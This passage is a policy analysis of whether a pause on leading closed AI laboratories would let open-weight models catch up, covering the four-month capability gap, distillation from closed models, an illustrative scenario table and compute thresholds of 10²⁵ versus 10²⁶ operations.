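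Many proposals would restrict the leading laboratories, which at the moment are mostly closed developers, and exempt smaller ones. In Epoch AI's data from June 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, a gap that held steady through the first half of the year, according to AI Central. The figure is an average over many tests, and open models may be further behind on work that the tests don't measure.

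If the leading closed developers stopped and open developers kept their pace, open models would catch up in four months. But open developers move at that pace partly because closed models show them what is possible, and partly because they train on those models' answers, a practice called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the American government for help against large-scale distillation, as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over the practice, according to Trivium China.

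During the first months of a pause, open models could still improve through distillation from closed models, but this would stop working once they were equally good. The table assumes a four-month gap, a twelve-month pause and no improvement in closed models. It gives progress in months at the normal rate, and the shares are illustrative.

| Share of open progress that depends on stronger models | Open models draw level after | Position after twelve months |
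|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 8 months ahead |
| Half | 4 months | 4 months ahead |
| Half, and closed companies block distillation from the start | 8 months | 2 months ahead |
| All | 4 months | Level, with no further progress |

Nobody knows the true share. DistilBERT suggests that it could be large, because matching its ability without its teacher would have taken roughly 30 times as much compute. If efficiency triples each year, that is about three years of progress. But DistilBERT is small and old, and its developers wanted only to copy an existing model with little compute. Open laboratories also have strong teacher models, such as R1.

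It is also unrealistic to assume that closed models would stand still. During a pause on large pretraining runs, the leading closed labs could continue post-training their existing base models, and DeepSeek's year of work on V3 shows how much that can add. If closed models kept improving at half their usual rate, open models improving at their full rate would need eight months to close the gap instead of four. The leading labs could reopen the gap quickly once the pause ended, since they would still have the most chips.

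Whether open developers would gain from a pause depends on its compute threshold. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would leave every known Chinese training run untouched, but a threshold of 10²⁵ would also stop the largest of them. Open developers would then lose their own best new base models as well as the closed models they learn from.
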